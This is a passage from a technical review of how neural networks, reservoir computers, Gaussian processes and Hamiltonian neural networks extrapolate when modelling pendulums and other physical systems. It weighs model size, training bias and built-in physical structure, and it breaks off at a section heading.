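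The encoding also guarantees that the model has an unstable balance point, as the real pendulum does. Suppose the model has correctly learned that the pendulum accelerates backwards at 30 degrees and forwards at $-30$ degrees, which is the same position as 330. The predicted acceleration varies continuously around the circle, so it must change from negative to positive somewhere between 30 and 330 degrees. A motionless pendulum would balance at that point, and on either side the predicted force would push it away. The data do not fix this point at exactly 180 degrees.

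The encoding gives the model no information about how the pendulum behaves at angles it has never seen. Swings of up to 30 degrees cover only a short arc of the circle, so they do not meet Xu and colleagues' condition that the training data extend in every direction. The cosine stays between 0.87 and 1 on this arc, so the data resemble those in their experiment with one input held constant. If the network wrongly adds a small multiple of $1-\cos\theta$ to the acceleration, an error of 0.01 at 30 degrees grows to 0.15 at 170 degrees, almost as large as the true acceleration there. This error averages to a net push in one direction over the full circle, so a pendulum rotating in that direction gains energy on every turn.

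According to Rocha and colleagues, a symmetry built into a model holds exactly at any distance from the training data, but only for the changes it covers. For the pendulum, it covers full turns, so a model trained at every angle from 0 to 360 degrees is equally accurate after a thousand rotations. It does not cover a change from 30 degrees to 170, so the prediction at 170 degrees still depends on what the network learned from small swings.

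## Which fitting function training selects, and whether model size matters

Recurrent networks can model both basins of the Duffing oscillator, but they do not learn to do so when trained on only one. Göring and colleagues looked for the cause in the random initial weights and in the changes that training makes to them.

### Starting weights that favour a single resting state

Glorot initialisation is a standard way to set the typical size of a network's random starting weights. Göring and colleagues multiplied that size by a factor called the gain. They ran each untrained network from many starting states until the motion settled, then computed the Shannon entropy of the final states. The entropy is zero if every run ends at the same point, and it rises as the end points spread out.

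At a gain of 0.3, typical of the low values used in this field, every network had zero entropy, so each had a single resting state. Some networks with higher gains had several resting states or cycles, but high-gain networks were almost impossible to train. In practice, training therefore nearly always starts from a system with one attractor.

This measurement is coarse, because either two resting points or one cycle can raise the entropy. It also cannot explain the failure by itself, because networks that saw both basins acquired a second attractor during training, presumably from similar starting weights. So the bias towards one attractor matters mainly when the data contain nothing to correct it.

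### Why training moves away from a correct model

To remove the influence of the starting weights, Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that already modelled both basins well and trained them further on one basin, in 20 separate runs per network. The error in that basin stayed about the same, while the error in the other rose about 20-fold, so starting with a good model of both basins was not enough to keep the networks accurate in both. They found the same effect in the Lorenz-like system and in a six-variable version of Lorenz-96, a simple model of the atmosphere.

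The effect depends on the fit being imperfect. If a network matched the recorded basin exactly, the gradient of the squared error would be zero and training would not change the weights. These networks still had a small error there, so training changed the weights to reduce it, and the loss did not penalize worse predictions in the other basin.

The curvature of the loss helps to explain how the damage happens. In each independent direction in the space of weights, the loss can curve upwards, curve downwards or stay flat. Göring and colleagues counted these directions at the correct models, once for the loss on both basins and once for the loss on one. The networks had 504 weights, and the averages were:

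| Shape of the loss | Data from both basins | Data from one basin |
|---|---|---|
| Curves upwards | 172 | 103 |
| Flat | 182 | 311 |
| Curves downwards | 150 | 90 |

The correct models are thus saddle points, from which the loss can still fall in some directions. Göring and colleagues argue that removing the second basin's data makes such a point easier to leave. Judging by the counts, flat directions seem to matter more here than downhill ones, which become fewer when that data is removed. The downhill curvature is also tiny, at most about 0.002, compared with 364 for the steepest upward curve. Moving the weights along a flat direction barely affects the fit to the recorded basin but may destroy the second attractor.

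The counts of flat directions come from only 5 of the 20 networks, depend on how small a curvature must be to be called flat, and describe only the starting point of retraining. Still, they support part of the argument about expressive power. A library whose terms are independent along the recorded trajectory has no flat directions, so further training would barely move a correct library model.

### Narrow valleys

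Göring and colleagues also compared networks trained on one basin with networks trained on both. They chose networks with about the same error on a trajectory in both training sets, then moved the weights in random directions until the loss on that trajectory had risen by 5%. On average, the networks trained on both basins reached this limit after smaller moves, so they lay in narrower valleys of the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data, tends to settle in wide valleys, so it could steer training away from the correct models.

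The width measurement is the weakest part of the analysis. A saddle point has no true width because the loss falls in some directions, although the estimates did settle after about 3,000 random directions. More seriously, the measured width depends on how the weights are scaled, not just on the motion the network predicts. Multiplying a network's outer weights by a constant and dividing the inner ones by it changes the width but leaves the predictions the same. The experiment also showed only a correlation, because it did not vary the width of a valley to see whether training then avoided it.

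Wide valleys in the loss are usually associated with good performance on new samples from the training distribution. Here they were associated with failure in another basin of attraction, so a training bias that helps on such samples may hurt extrapolation.

### A reservoir computer that found the missing attractor

Training on one basin sometimes works. *Learning Beyond Experience* (Norton, Zhang and Girvan, 2025) used the same Duffing equation and constants, and trained a reservoir computer with 75 nodes on ten trajectories from one basin. Given ten readings from a new start, the reservoir computer predicted the unseen resting position and, in most cases, which of the two positions the motion would reach. It did so even when the readings included only the mass's position, not its velocity. Most of its errors were near the boundary between the basins.

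Success depended on how far from the centre the training trajectories started. Norton and colleagues drew the starting points from a square in the plane of position and velocity. When the square extended at least about 7 units from the centre, a reservoir trained on one basin did as well as one trained on both. When it extended only 4 units, the reservoir missed the second attractor and produced a false one near $x=1.11$.

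The equation suggests why. A mass released at rest from $x=7$ passes the right-hand resting position at 3.16 with a speed of about 7, crosses the middle and settles at $-3.16$, so its trajectory belongs to the left basin. Data from wide starts therefore cover the right-hand positions at high speed, and the model only has to fill in the slower motion there, which is closer to interpolation than the phrase "unseen basin" suggests.

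It may also reconcile the two studies. Göring and colleagues tested their models on starting states from an area of 40 square units, and the 75-node reservoir failed on a square with an area of 64. If the earlier training trajectories started in the same small area, such data were not enough in either study.

The two reservoirs differed in other ways too. Göring and colleagues used 500 nodes, fitted the output weights by plain least squares and supplied one reading before each forecast. Norton and colleagues added noise to the training inputs and penalised large output weights. They suggest that a preference for small weights favours simple laws, but leave testing the penalty's effect on extrapolation to future work.

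Their second system, an iron pendulum above three magnets with finely interwoven basins of attraction, required a much larger model. A reservoir of 2,500 nodes, trained on 100 trajectories that all ended at one magnet, predicted the correct magnet 67% of the time. Always picking the magnet nearest to the last reading was correct 47% of the time. Despite its size, the reservoir found the two magnets missing from its training data, although it wrongly predicted a small cycle around one of them.

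### Two equally flexible models that extrapolate differently

Flexibility and extrapolation are easier to separate in Gaussian processes than in networks. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Its kernel $k$ gives the correlation between the function's values at two inputs. *GPatt*, a 2013 paper on extrapolating patterns, states that the kernel "encodes all inductive biases".

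Suppose that the only data are two exact readings of a pendulum's acceleration: $-0.5$ at 30 degrees and $+0.5$ at $-30$ degrees. If the process has mean zero and a kernel that depends only on the distance $d$ between two angles, with $k(0)=1$, its average prediction is

$$\hat a(\theta)=-\frac12\;\frac{k(\theta-\pi/6)-k(\theta+\pi/6)}{1-k(\pi/3)} .$$

Now compare two kernels:

$$k_{\text{smooth}}(d)=e^{-d^2/2},\qquad k_{\text{wave}}(d)=e^{-d^2/200}\cos d .$$

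The smooth kernel is a common default, called the squared exponential. The wave kernel is one component of a family introduced by Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*. The two kernels give these predictions:

| Angle | True acceleration | Smooth kernel | Wave kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| 90° | −1.00 | −0.55 | −0.98 |
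| 170° | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| 270° | +1.00 | 0.00 | +0.89 |

Both models fit the readings exactly, and their predictions are nearly the same between readings. Farther out, the smooth kernel's prediction returns to the mean of zero because distant angles are unrelated under that kernel. The wave kernel's prediction continues the oscillation and fades slowly.

The two models are equally expressive in principle. Both kernels give some weight to every frequency, so each process can fit any finite set of readings and approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval. The models differ in which functions they make probable. The wave kernel makes functions without its particular rhythm very improbable, so it would take a lot of data to outweigh that prior.

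The example has the correct period built in. Two readings cannot reveal the period, since a kernel with twice the period would fit them equally well, but longer recordings can. Wilson and Adams combined ten wave components and chose their frequencies by maximising the probability of the data. They trained the model on 200 months of carbon dioxide readings from Hawaii and tested it on the next 301 months. All the kernels they compared fit the training months essentially equally well, but only the combined wave kernel, which had learned the yearly cycle from more than 16 repetitions, forecast the later data accurately.

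That kernel family can approximate any kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs, including the standard ones that failed. The most flexible choice therefore extrapolated best. The test was to continue a pattern forward in time after it had already repeated many times, which is easier than predicting a pendulum's motion at the top of its circle from data on small swings.

As Wilson and Adams recount, Radford Neal observed in the 1990s that Bayesian neural networks, which average over many settings of the weights, become Gaussian processes as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. Even at infinite width, such a network makes a definite average prediction away from the data, so widening a network does not necessarily make its extrapolation more arbitrary.

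### Soft preferences and hard restrictions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends giving a model a very large hypothesis class and a soft preference for simple functions within it. Wilson calls hard restrictions "arguably undesirable" because they rule out functions that may be true.

Polynomials provide his main example. Instead of limiting the degree, one can allow a high degree and penalise the higher powers more heavily:

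$$\text{loss}=\text{misfit}+\sum_j\gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1 .$$

Here $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. Wilson compared a degree-2 polynomial, a degree-15 polynomial and a degree-15 polynomial with this penalty on three problems of differing complexity. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two at every amount of data.

He supports the recommendation with a bound on the generalisation gap that does not depend on the size of the class. Let $P(h)$ be the prior probability of a hypothesis $h$, assigned before anyone sees the data, and let $\Delta$ be the range of the loss. The generalisation gap then exceeds the following limit with a probability of no more than $\delta$:

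$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

A function that compresses to a small file can have a high prior probability, even if the class also contains very complicated functions. If a model trained on a million independent samples compresses to 1,000 bits, then with 99% confidence its expected loss on new samples exceeds its training loss by at most about 2% of the loss range. This counters the claim by Gao and colleagues that a very expressive class must generalise poorly. But this bound, like theirs, applies only to new samples from the training distribution, so it gives no guarantee at 170 degrees.

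The polynomial penalty would be harmful there. It favours low powers, so with the noisy small-swing readings considered earlier, training would often select the straight line $-x$ over the sine, and the model would be badly wrong at large angles. A soft preference for simplicity helps only if the true law is simple by the same measure.

Wilson's better evidence concerns symmetry. Residual pathway priors, a method from 2021, combine a symmetric network with a penalised unrestricted part. On molecules, whose properties do not change under rotation, the method worked as well as a network with exact symmetry built in, and it learned near-perfect symmetry from very little data. It did much better than such a network where the symmetry was only approximate or absent. Built-in symmetry can also be inexact. Convolutional networks are designed to treat a shifted image in the same way, but they lose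 some of this property because they sample pixels coarsely, and trained vision transformers can end up closer to exact shift symmetry.

The advantage of a soft preference is that data can override it, but only where there are data. A model trained on small swings has no data at 170 degrees to correct a mistaken preference, so the mistake is about as harmful there as a mistaken restriction. A correct restriction is safer than a correct preference because it removes the wrong functions.

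An example from Richter and Kilbertus shows how a soft preference can fail even when the library contains the exact law. The true law is $f=\phi_1+\phi_2$, where the two library terms are uncorrelated on the data and have unit size. The model adds a flexible network $g$ to the library and minimises

$$\|f-(w_1\phi_1+w_2\phi_2+g)\|^2+\lambda_2\|g\|^2+\mu\big(|w_1|+|w_2|\big).$$

The penalty on $g$ is meant to keep the network's contribution small, and the penalty on the coefficients is meant to keep the equation short. With $\lambda_2=0.1$ and $\mu=0.05$, the loss is lowest when the library coefficients are 0.725 instead of 1 and the network supplies another 0.25 of each term. The model then reproduces 97.5% of the law on the data. Far from the data, only the library's 72.5% is sure to stay correct, and the network's 25% depends on how it extrapolates.

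Richter and Kilbertus therefore add a penalty on any overlap between the network and the library terms. Increasing this penalty shrinks the overlap on the data towards zero. But the penalty discourages overlap without forbidding it, and it is measured only at recorded states, so it cannot constrain the network elsewhere. Removing the network would avoid this problem, but then the model could not represent any effect missing from the library.

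In *MPINeuralODE*, Yang, Malpica-Morales and colleagues (2026) trained neural ODEs on the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how predator and prey populations cycle. On starting states not used in training, an ordinary neural ODE had a mean squared error of 20.46. The error fell to 16.56 with a soft penalty for departing from the true vector field at visited states, and to 15.63 when they also trained on a wider range of starting states. A model restricted to the exact form of the equations, with only their four constants left to learn, had an error of 0.0000032.

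The comparison exaggerates the benefit of hard restrictions in general, because the restricted model was given the true form of the law. The networks also failed badly, with typical errors around 4 in populations with equilibrium values of 3 and 1.5. But the soft penalty used the true law too, although the paper describes its method as needing "no knowledge of the governing equations". The same knowledge was far more useful as a restriction than as a penalty. If the restricted form had been wrong, like the Duffing library without its cubic term, more data could not have corrected it.

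### When the size of a recurrent network makes no difference

The clearest results on size concern recurrent networks that must continue a sequence beyond the length seen in training. Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets*, analysed a linear network, the "student", that learns from the outputs of a smaller one, the "teacher". Each has the form

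$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Bx_t,\qquad y_t=Cs_t ,$$

where $x_t$ is the input and $s_t$ the hidden state. A single input pulse produces the outputs $CB, CAB, CA^2B$ and so on, and these outputs determine how the network responds to every input.

Training on sequences of length $k$ fixes only the first $k$ of these outputs. If the student's hidden state has more than $k$ dimensions, the student can match all $k$ and then continue in almost any way. In this setting, the argument about expressive power is correct that the class contains functions that fit the training data perfectly but extrapolate arbitrarily badly.

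Gradient descent nevertheless avoids them. The theorem assumes that $A$ is symmetric and that training starts with $B$ equal to the transpose of $C$. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues show that very small random weights approximately reach this condition early in training, and that training in small steps then preserves it. The student's outputs therefore take the form

$$CA^jB=\sum_i c_i^2\,a_i^{\,j},$$

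where the $a_i$ are the eigenvalues of $A$ and the weights $c_i^2$ cannot be negative. If the teacher has $\hat d$ hidden dimensions, $k$ is greater than $2\hat d$ and training reaches zero error, the student matches the teacher for ever, however large the student is.

In the simplest case, the teacher has one hidden dimension and produces 1, 0.9 and 0.81. For a student that fits these outputs, the weights sum to 1, the weighted average of the $a_i$ is 0.9, and the weighted average of their squares is 0.81. The variance is $0.81-0.9^2=0$, so every $a_i$ with nonzero weight must equal 0.9, and the next output must be 0.729. If negative weights were allowed, a student could fit the same three outputs and produce any next output. Training therefore has the same effect as a hard restriction on the class, even though the class is no smaller.

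The experiments agree with the theorem. With a teacher of 5 dimensions and a student of 40, the error beyond the training length was low when $k$ exceeded 10 and high otherwise. Students of 100 and 200 dimensions gave the same result. It also held in tests without the symmetry conditions and in tests with GRUs. A GRU with 100 hidden units, learning from a GRU with 10, failed to extrapolate after training on sequences of length 30 but succeeded with length 60. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues report qualitatively identical results with 200 and 500 units. Gao and colleagues also used 500 units per layer in the pendulum GRU whose poor extrapolation they attributed to its expressive power.

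However, the theorem does not cover a pendulum, even for small swings, because those need complex eigenvalues and a symmetric matrix has only real ones. In each experiment, the teacher was a network of the same kind as the student, so the student could easily represent a good model. The tests covered only extrapolation to longer times, not whether a learned force law holds at new energies.

### Tests of size on physical systems

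Few experiments vary the size of a model of a physical system, keep the data fixed and measure the error outside the training range. Most older work on size measures performance on new data similar to the training data, and neither of the two results below measures extrapolation. Ribeiro, Hendriks and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Occam's Razor in System Identification*, studied double descent in models of dynamics. In double descent, the error on validation data first falls and then rises as a model grows, and it falls again once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly. The 2023 survey *Deep networks for system identification* plots an example in which the one-step test error has the traditional U shape, but against the magnitude of the parameters instead of their number.

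Yang and colleagues tried neural ODEs with 2 to 6 hidden layers of 32 to 256 units on the predator–prey system. Networks with 2 or 3 layers, or with 32 or 64 units, did worse than their chosen network of 4 layers of 128 units. Networks larger than the chosen one had about the same long-run error. In their full method, changing the number of units altered the validation error by up to 12% and changing the number of layers by up to 18%, compared with 35% for the learning rate and 42% for the weight on the physics penalty. Small networks gave no advantage, but this is weak evidence about extrapolation because the held-out initial conditions came from the training distribution.

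*Generative Adaptation of Dynamics to Environmental Shifts via Weight-space Diffusion* (2025) tested enlarged versions of two existing methods, CAMEL and GEPS, on unfamiliar conditions. In both methods, one network adjusts another to each new environment. Such methods normally have fewer than 50 million parameters, but the enlarged versions were comparable in size to a model with about 380 million. On a fluid flowing past a cylinder and a system of reacting chemicals, the extra size did not effectively reduce errors inside or outside the training domain. This is evidence against size as a remedy for poor extrapolation, but it does not support size as the cause, since the errors did not clearly worsen.

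*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) isolated the effect of the inputs more sharply in a test on repeating sequences. It compared hidden states of 16, 64 and 256 dimensions in a sequence model, with everything else fixed. When the inputs included waves of exactly the right frequencies, the error outside the training range did not depend on the size of the hidden state. In a related test with these inputs, three types of sequence model had error rates of almost zero out to position 4,096. With a learned code for each position instead, all three had error rates of about 98%, no better than guessing. The inputs determined whether the models extrapolated, much as the choice of kernel did in the pendulum example.

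None of these experiments directly tests the effect of size on the pendulum or Duffing problem. A direct test would train networks of many widths on the same small swings, select those with equal training error and compare their predicted accelerations at 170 degrees. If excess expressive power were the cause, the error there should grow steadily with width. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with different starting weights and penalties, because Göring and colleagues found that even networks with 504 weights lose a basin they have already learned.

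## Building mechanics into the network

Researchers can also restrict a network by building in a law that holds for a whole class of physical systems, such as conservation of energy. The network can then represent fewer functions, and it often predicts better. But building in a law also supplies knowledge about the system, and often involves changing the coordinates or the solver. Better predictions therefore don't prove that the original network had too much expressive power.

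### Learning an energy instead of a vector field

Hamiltonian mechanics describes a system by its positions $q$ and momenta $p$, and derives all its motion from one function, the energy or Hamiltonian $H(q,p)$. Hamilton's equations are

$$\dot q=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\ \text{ for the positions and }\ \dot p=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\ \text{ for the momenta}.$$

For the pendulum in the units used earlier, the momentum equals the angular velocity, and $H=\tfrac12p^2+1-\cos q$ gives back $\dot q=p$ and $\dot p=-\sin q$.

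A Hamiltonian neural network (HNN) puts a network in place of the known energy. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, introduced the modern version, although *Learning Neural Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2022) traces the general idea back to the 1990s. The network takes $q$ and $p$ (and in some versions a control parameter) and returns a single number $\hat H$. Automatic differentiation, which also computes the gradients for training, gives the slopes of $\hat H$ with respect to its inputs. Training adjusts the weights until those slopes match the measured rates of change:

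$$\mathcal L=\Big\|\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial p}-\dot q\Big\|^2+\Big\|\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial q}+\dot p\Big\|^2 .$$

No measurement of energy enters this loss. To make a prediction, a solver such as RK4 integrates the learned vector field from a starting state. Along the resulting motion,

$$\frac{d\hat H}{dt}=\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial p}-\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial\hat H}{\partial q}=0,$$

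so the model conserves its learned energy exactly, apart from solver error. The motion is also symplectic, which for a single pendulum means that a patch of states keeps its area as it moves. According to *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026), a solver with a fixed time step cannot preserve both properties unless it reproduces the exact solution.

Lagrangian networks are similar but learn the Lagrangian, which is usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy and depends on velocities instead of momenta. This is convenient because momenta can be hard to obtain. In a double pendulum, for example, each momentum depends on both angular velocities and on the angle between the rods. Chen, Matsubara and Yaguchi (2022), in *KAM Theory Meets Statistical Learning Theory*, found that an ordinary HNN failed on a double pendulum when they gave it velocities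 instead of momenta. To remedy this, they added a second network that learns the change of coordinates. They also proved that HNNs can approximate the vector field of any sufficiently smooth energy function on a bounded region, so the hypothesis class is still very large.

Greydanus and colleagues compared HNNs with ordinary networks that output the rates of change directly. For the mechanical systems, both kinds of network had three layers, 200 hidden units and tanh activations. In the table, the test loss measures errors in the rates of change at single states, and the energy error is the mean squared difference between the true and predicted total energy during a rollout.

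| System | Test loss, ordinary | Test loss, HNN | Energy error, ordinary | Energy error, HNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.170 | 0.00038 |
| Ideal pendulum | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| Real pendulum | 0.0022 | 0.0060 | 0.390 | 0.014 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.000030 | 0.0000028 | 0.063 | 0.000039 |
| Pendulum images | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.0093 | 0.00015 |

For the mass on a spring, the two networks fit equally well, but the HNN's energy error was about 450 times smaller. Small errors in the ordinary network's vector field made its rollouts spiral inwards or outwards. An HNN prevents this by conserving its learned energy. For the ideal pendulum, the HNN reduced the energy error by less than a factor of two.

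The real pendulum had a little friction, which an HNN cannot represent, and the HNN's test loss was nearly three times the ordinary network's. The HNN still tracked the energy better, because the pendulum's energy fell by less than the ordinary network's predicted energy drifted.

The models in this comparison differ in little besides the conservation law. However, for the spring and the ideal pendulum, the test trajectories had energies from the same range as the training ones. The results therefore measure the accuracy of long rollouts, not how an HNN behaves at higher energies.

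### Conserving the wrong energy

A network can learn an energy that is conserved but has the wrong shape where there are no data. The two false pendulums from earlier, whose force beyond 30 degrees was either a straight line or a constant, are both Hamiltonian systems. Each exactly conserves an energy of the form $\tfrac12p^2+V(q)$, but its motion at large angles is badly wrong.

Hamiltonian systems can be patched much like the vector fields in the theorem of Göring and colleagues. Adding a smooth bump to the potential energy at unrecorded angles leaves the fit unchanged and keeps the system Hamiltonian. The bump can create a false well in which the pendulum swings back and forth, but it can't create an attracting resting point, because the motion preserves area in phase space.

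Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, question whether HNNs conserve even the true energy better than ordinary neural ODEs do. They consider any model whose vector field differs from the true one by less than $\delta$ throughout a bounded region. If $\hat z(t)$ is the predicted state, they show that

$$\big|H(\hat z(T))-H(\hat z(0))\big|\le T\,\delta\,\max\|\nabla H\| .$$

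The limit grows in proportion to time. An HNN would avoid this growth if $\hat H$ stayed close to $H$, but Gruver and colleagues argue that small errors in the slopes of $\hat H$ can add up to an arbitrarily large difference between the two functions.

Their result assumes a bounded region, where the difference $\hat H-H$ cannot become arbitrarily large. If a path of length $D$ inside the region connects two states, the difference changes by at most $\delta D$ between them. Since $\hat H$ is constant during the rollout, the true energy can drift by at most $\delta D$, however long the rollout lasts.

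For a pendulum swinging up to 60 degrees with $\delta=0.01$, the HNN's energy error stays below about 0.02 indefinitely, while the limit on an unconstrained network's error reaches 0.5, the pendulum's entire energy, after about seven swings. The HNN's advantage requires accurate slopes at every state the rollout visits, and a model lacks these outside its training range.

Gruver and colleagues found that energy errors grew roughly linearly with time in both Hamiltonian and non-Hamiltonian models. A model's energy error depended on the accuracy of its rollouts, and hardly at all on whether it was Hamiltonian. Their systems had more moving parts than a single pendulum, so one possible reason is that the rollouts reached states where the slopes were less accurate.

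### Separating the ingredients of a Hamiltonian network

Unlike a network that predicts the next state, an HNN predicts rates of change, conserves its learned energy, and produces symplectic motion. Many versions also have second-order structure, in which positions change only through velocities and forces change only the velocities.

Gruver and colleagues tested these ingredients on simulated chains of pendulums, described by angles, and on pendulums linked by springs, described by Cartesian coordinates. They ran each model for 20 times the length of the training trajectories, took the geometric mean of its relative error over the rollout, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

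To test the symplectic property, they added a penalty to an ordinary neural ODE. A vector field $F$ on the whole space comes from some energy function exactly when the matrix $J\,DF$ is symmetric, where $DF$ contains the derivatives of $F$ and $J$ is the fixed matrix that turns the slopes of $H$ into Hamilton's equations. The penalty was

$$\big\|(J\,DF)^{\mathsf T}-J\,DF\big\|^2 .$$

For a single pendulum, making this zero rules out friction, among other things. Even at its best strength, the penalty barely changed the rollouts. In systems with more than a couple of moving parts, models that satisfied the condition more closely tended to predict worse.

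This comes close to testing expressive power alone, because the penalty steers the model towards a much smaller set of vector fields without adding new coordinates, a new solver or an equation for the particular system. If the main problem were that the model could represent too many vector fields, the penalty should have helped. But the penalty was soft, and the test extended the rollouts in time without separately testing higher energies.

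Second-order structure made a large difference. Gruver and colleagues fixed one of the neural ODE's equations and let the network learn only the acceleration $A$:

$$\dot q=v,\qquad \dot v=A(q,v).$$

Second-order structure brought the neural ODE much closer to the HNN, without conserving energy or making the motion symplectic. HNNs also improved when they had this structure. An ordinary neural ODE has to learn from data that the angle changes at the rate $\omega$, and the rate learned by a tanh network eventually levels off beyond the recorded speeds. A second-order model has this rule built in, so the rule is exact at every speed, although the model's acceleration can still be wrong. The restriction reduces the set of functions the model can represent, but it does so by supplying half of the equations.

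The second-order neural ODE did as well as the HNN or slightly better on the spring pendulums, but the HNN did better on the chains of pendulums. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the coordinates. When the chain is described by angles, its kinetic energy depends on the positions of all its links, and differentiating it produces many more terms, so the energy is a simpler function to learn than the acceleration. In Cartesian coordinates, the two are about equally complicated, and the HNN's advantage disappears.

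When the systems included drag, the second-order model nearly matched a version of *Symplectic ODE-Net* that could represent drag, with a fraction of the parameters. On simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, HNNs did worse than plain neural ODEs because they had trouble fitting even the training data. The second-order model did best on the robots, but it also updated positions using the average of the old and new velocities, which is more accurate than the baseline's Euler steps. The comparison therefore changed the integrator as well as the structure. On two further systems, a magnetic pendulum and a spinning rotor, the plain neural ODE beat both the HNN and the second-order model.

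A newer study limits how far the result about second-order structure applies. Meltzer, Eidnes and Stasik (2026), in *Learning partially observed systems with neural Hamiltonian ordinary differential equations*, joined three masses in a triangle with nonlinear springs and hid one mass during training. All the models received the distances between the masses. After rollouts 20 times as long as the training window, the median squared errors were:

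| Model | Visible masses | Hidden mass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 13.8 | 474 |
| Second-order neural ODE | 104 | 460,000 |
| HNN that learns the total energy | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| HNN that learns only the potential energy | 0.00024 | 0.00042 |

Here second-order structure made the neural ODE worse, while the Hamiltonian models remained stable. This is likely because the second-order neural ODE outputs the force on each mass separately, and no measurement directly corrects its output for the hidden mass. If the potential energy depends only on distances, the masses exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so the motion of the visible masses also reveals the force on the hidden one.

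The most accurate model was also given the masses and the formula for kinetic energy, which reduced its error on the visible masses about 840-fold compared with the other HNN. Much of this gain comes from being given part of the law. The starting conditions for testing came from the same ranges as those for training, so this again tests longer times.

### A pendulum faster than any in the data

*Improving Hamiltonian Learning Through Local Energy Decomposition* (Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette, 2026) compared a standard HNN with a new version, LM-HNN, at energies above the training range. LM-HNN separates kinetic from potential energy and builds each from small networks that take only neighbouring parts of the system as input.

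For the pendulum, training energies ran from 0.05 to 4, and test energies were 6 and 8. A pendulum needs an energy of only 2 to go over the top, so the training data already covered every angle. The test data differed in momentum, which never exceeded 2.83 in training but stays between 3.46 and 4 at an energy of 8. Both models received the sine and cosine of the angle, used the same solver and had about 8,800 parameters.

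The standard HNN learned an unrestricted function of angle and momentum. LM-HNN used

$$\hat H(q,p)=\tfrac12\,a(q)\,p^2+V(q),$$

where networks supply $a$ and $V$. Since the data cover the full circle, neither network has to extrapolate. The fixed factor $p^2$ carries the model to higher speeds, much as a correct library term does.

The standard HNN has to extrapolate how energy depends on momentum. Suppose its learned energy becomes a straight line in $p$ beyond $p = 2.83$. The rate of turning is the slope of this line, so it stays at 2.83 however fast the pendulum should turn. At an energy of 8, the true average rate is about 3.73, so over the 10 time units of the test the model would fall behind by nine radians, almost one and a half turns.

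Li and colleagues also tested a double pendulum, a weakly coupled pair of fast and slow oscillators, and chains of eight masses joined by three kinds of nonlinear spring. The table gives the squared error at the end of each rollout, divided by the variance of the true trajectory, so a value near 1 means the error is about as large as the motion.

| System | HNN, familiar energies | HNN, higher energies | LM-HNN, familiar energies | LM-HNN, higher energies |
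|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.000027 | 1.3 | 0.000000041 | 0.000000027 |
| Double pendulum | 0.043 | 1.7 | 0.0000032 | 0.0000081 |
| Chain, polynomial springs | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.0049 | 0.065 |
| Chain, Toda springs | 0.70 | 1.7 | 0.0067 | 0.013 |
| Chain, Morse springs | 0.51 | 1.2 | 0.0015 | 0.0048 |
| Fast and slow oscillators | 0.0087 | 0.48 | 0.0018 | 0.14 |

The pendulum gives the clearest result. The standard HNN was very accurate at training energies but failed at higher ones, even though it conserved its learned energy in both cases. LM-HNN lost no accuracy at the higher energies. Two other structure-preserving models also failed, with errors of 0.61 and 1.0, but they took the raw angle as input, so the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the coordinates.

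The other rows need more caution. On the chains, the standard HNN was already inaccurate at familiar energies. LM-HNN's errors also rose at higher energies, because the springs stretched further than in training. For the fast and slow oscillators, only 9 of the 30 test states exceeded the highest training energy, though all 30 had larger amplitudes than in training. LM-HNN's error rose about 78-fold in this test, compared with 55-fold for the HNN. Fixing the kinetic energy as quadratic doesn't help the network predict the potential energy at unfamiliar positions, so an LM-HNN trained only on small pendulum swings would still have to extrapolate $V$ to 170 degrees.

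Li and colleagues removed parts of LM-HNN to find out which ones mattered, but they tested the changes only on the chains and at energies familiar from training. Without the separation of kinetic and potential energy, the error on the polynomial chain rose from 0.0049 to 0.038. When each energy network took the whole chain as input, it rose to 0.055. Giving every site and spring its own networks multiplied the number of parameters by 8.5, which lowered the error on the polynomial chain but raised it on the Toda chain. The form of the energy thus mattered more consistently than the number of parameters.

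They also tried restrictions on systems where they were false:

| Restriction | Error where true | Error of a looser version | Error where false | Error of a looser version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each spring's energy depends only on its own stretch | 0.00025 | 0.0049 | 0.87 | 0.0021 |
| Each mass has a separate quadratic kinetic energy | 0.0049 | 0.011 | 1.6 | 0.015 |

The two restrictions reduced the error about 20-fold and twofold where they were true, and raised it about 400-fold and 100-fold where they were false. Each restriction shrinks the class of functions the network can represent whether or not it is true, so the size of that class cannot explain why the restriction helps when true and hurts when false.

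One comparison fits part of the argument about expressive power. Li and colleagues replaced the HNN's activation functions with sines, which made rapidly varying functions easier to learn. The sine network had about the same number of parameters, but the change raised the rollout error on the polynomial chain from 0.20 to at least 3.3. The network fitted the training trajectories closely but was inaccurate between them because it had learned fine detail that the data didn't support. But networks with ordinary activations can also approximate rapidly varying functions if they are wide enough, so the change mostly affected which functions training tends to find.

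### Leaving a gap in known equations

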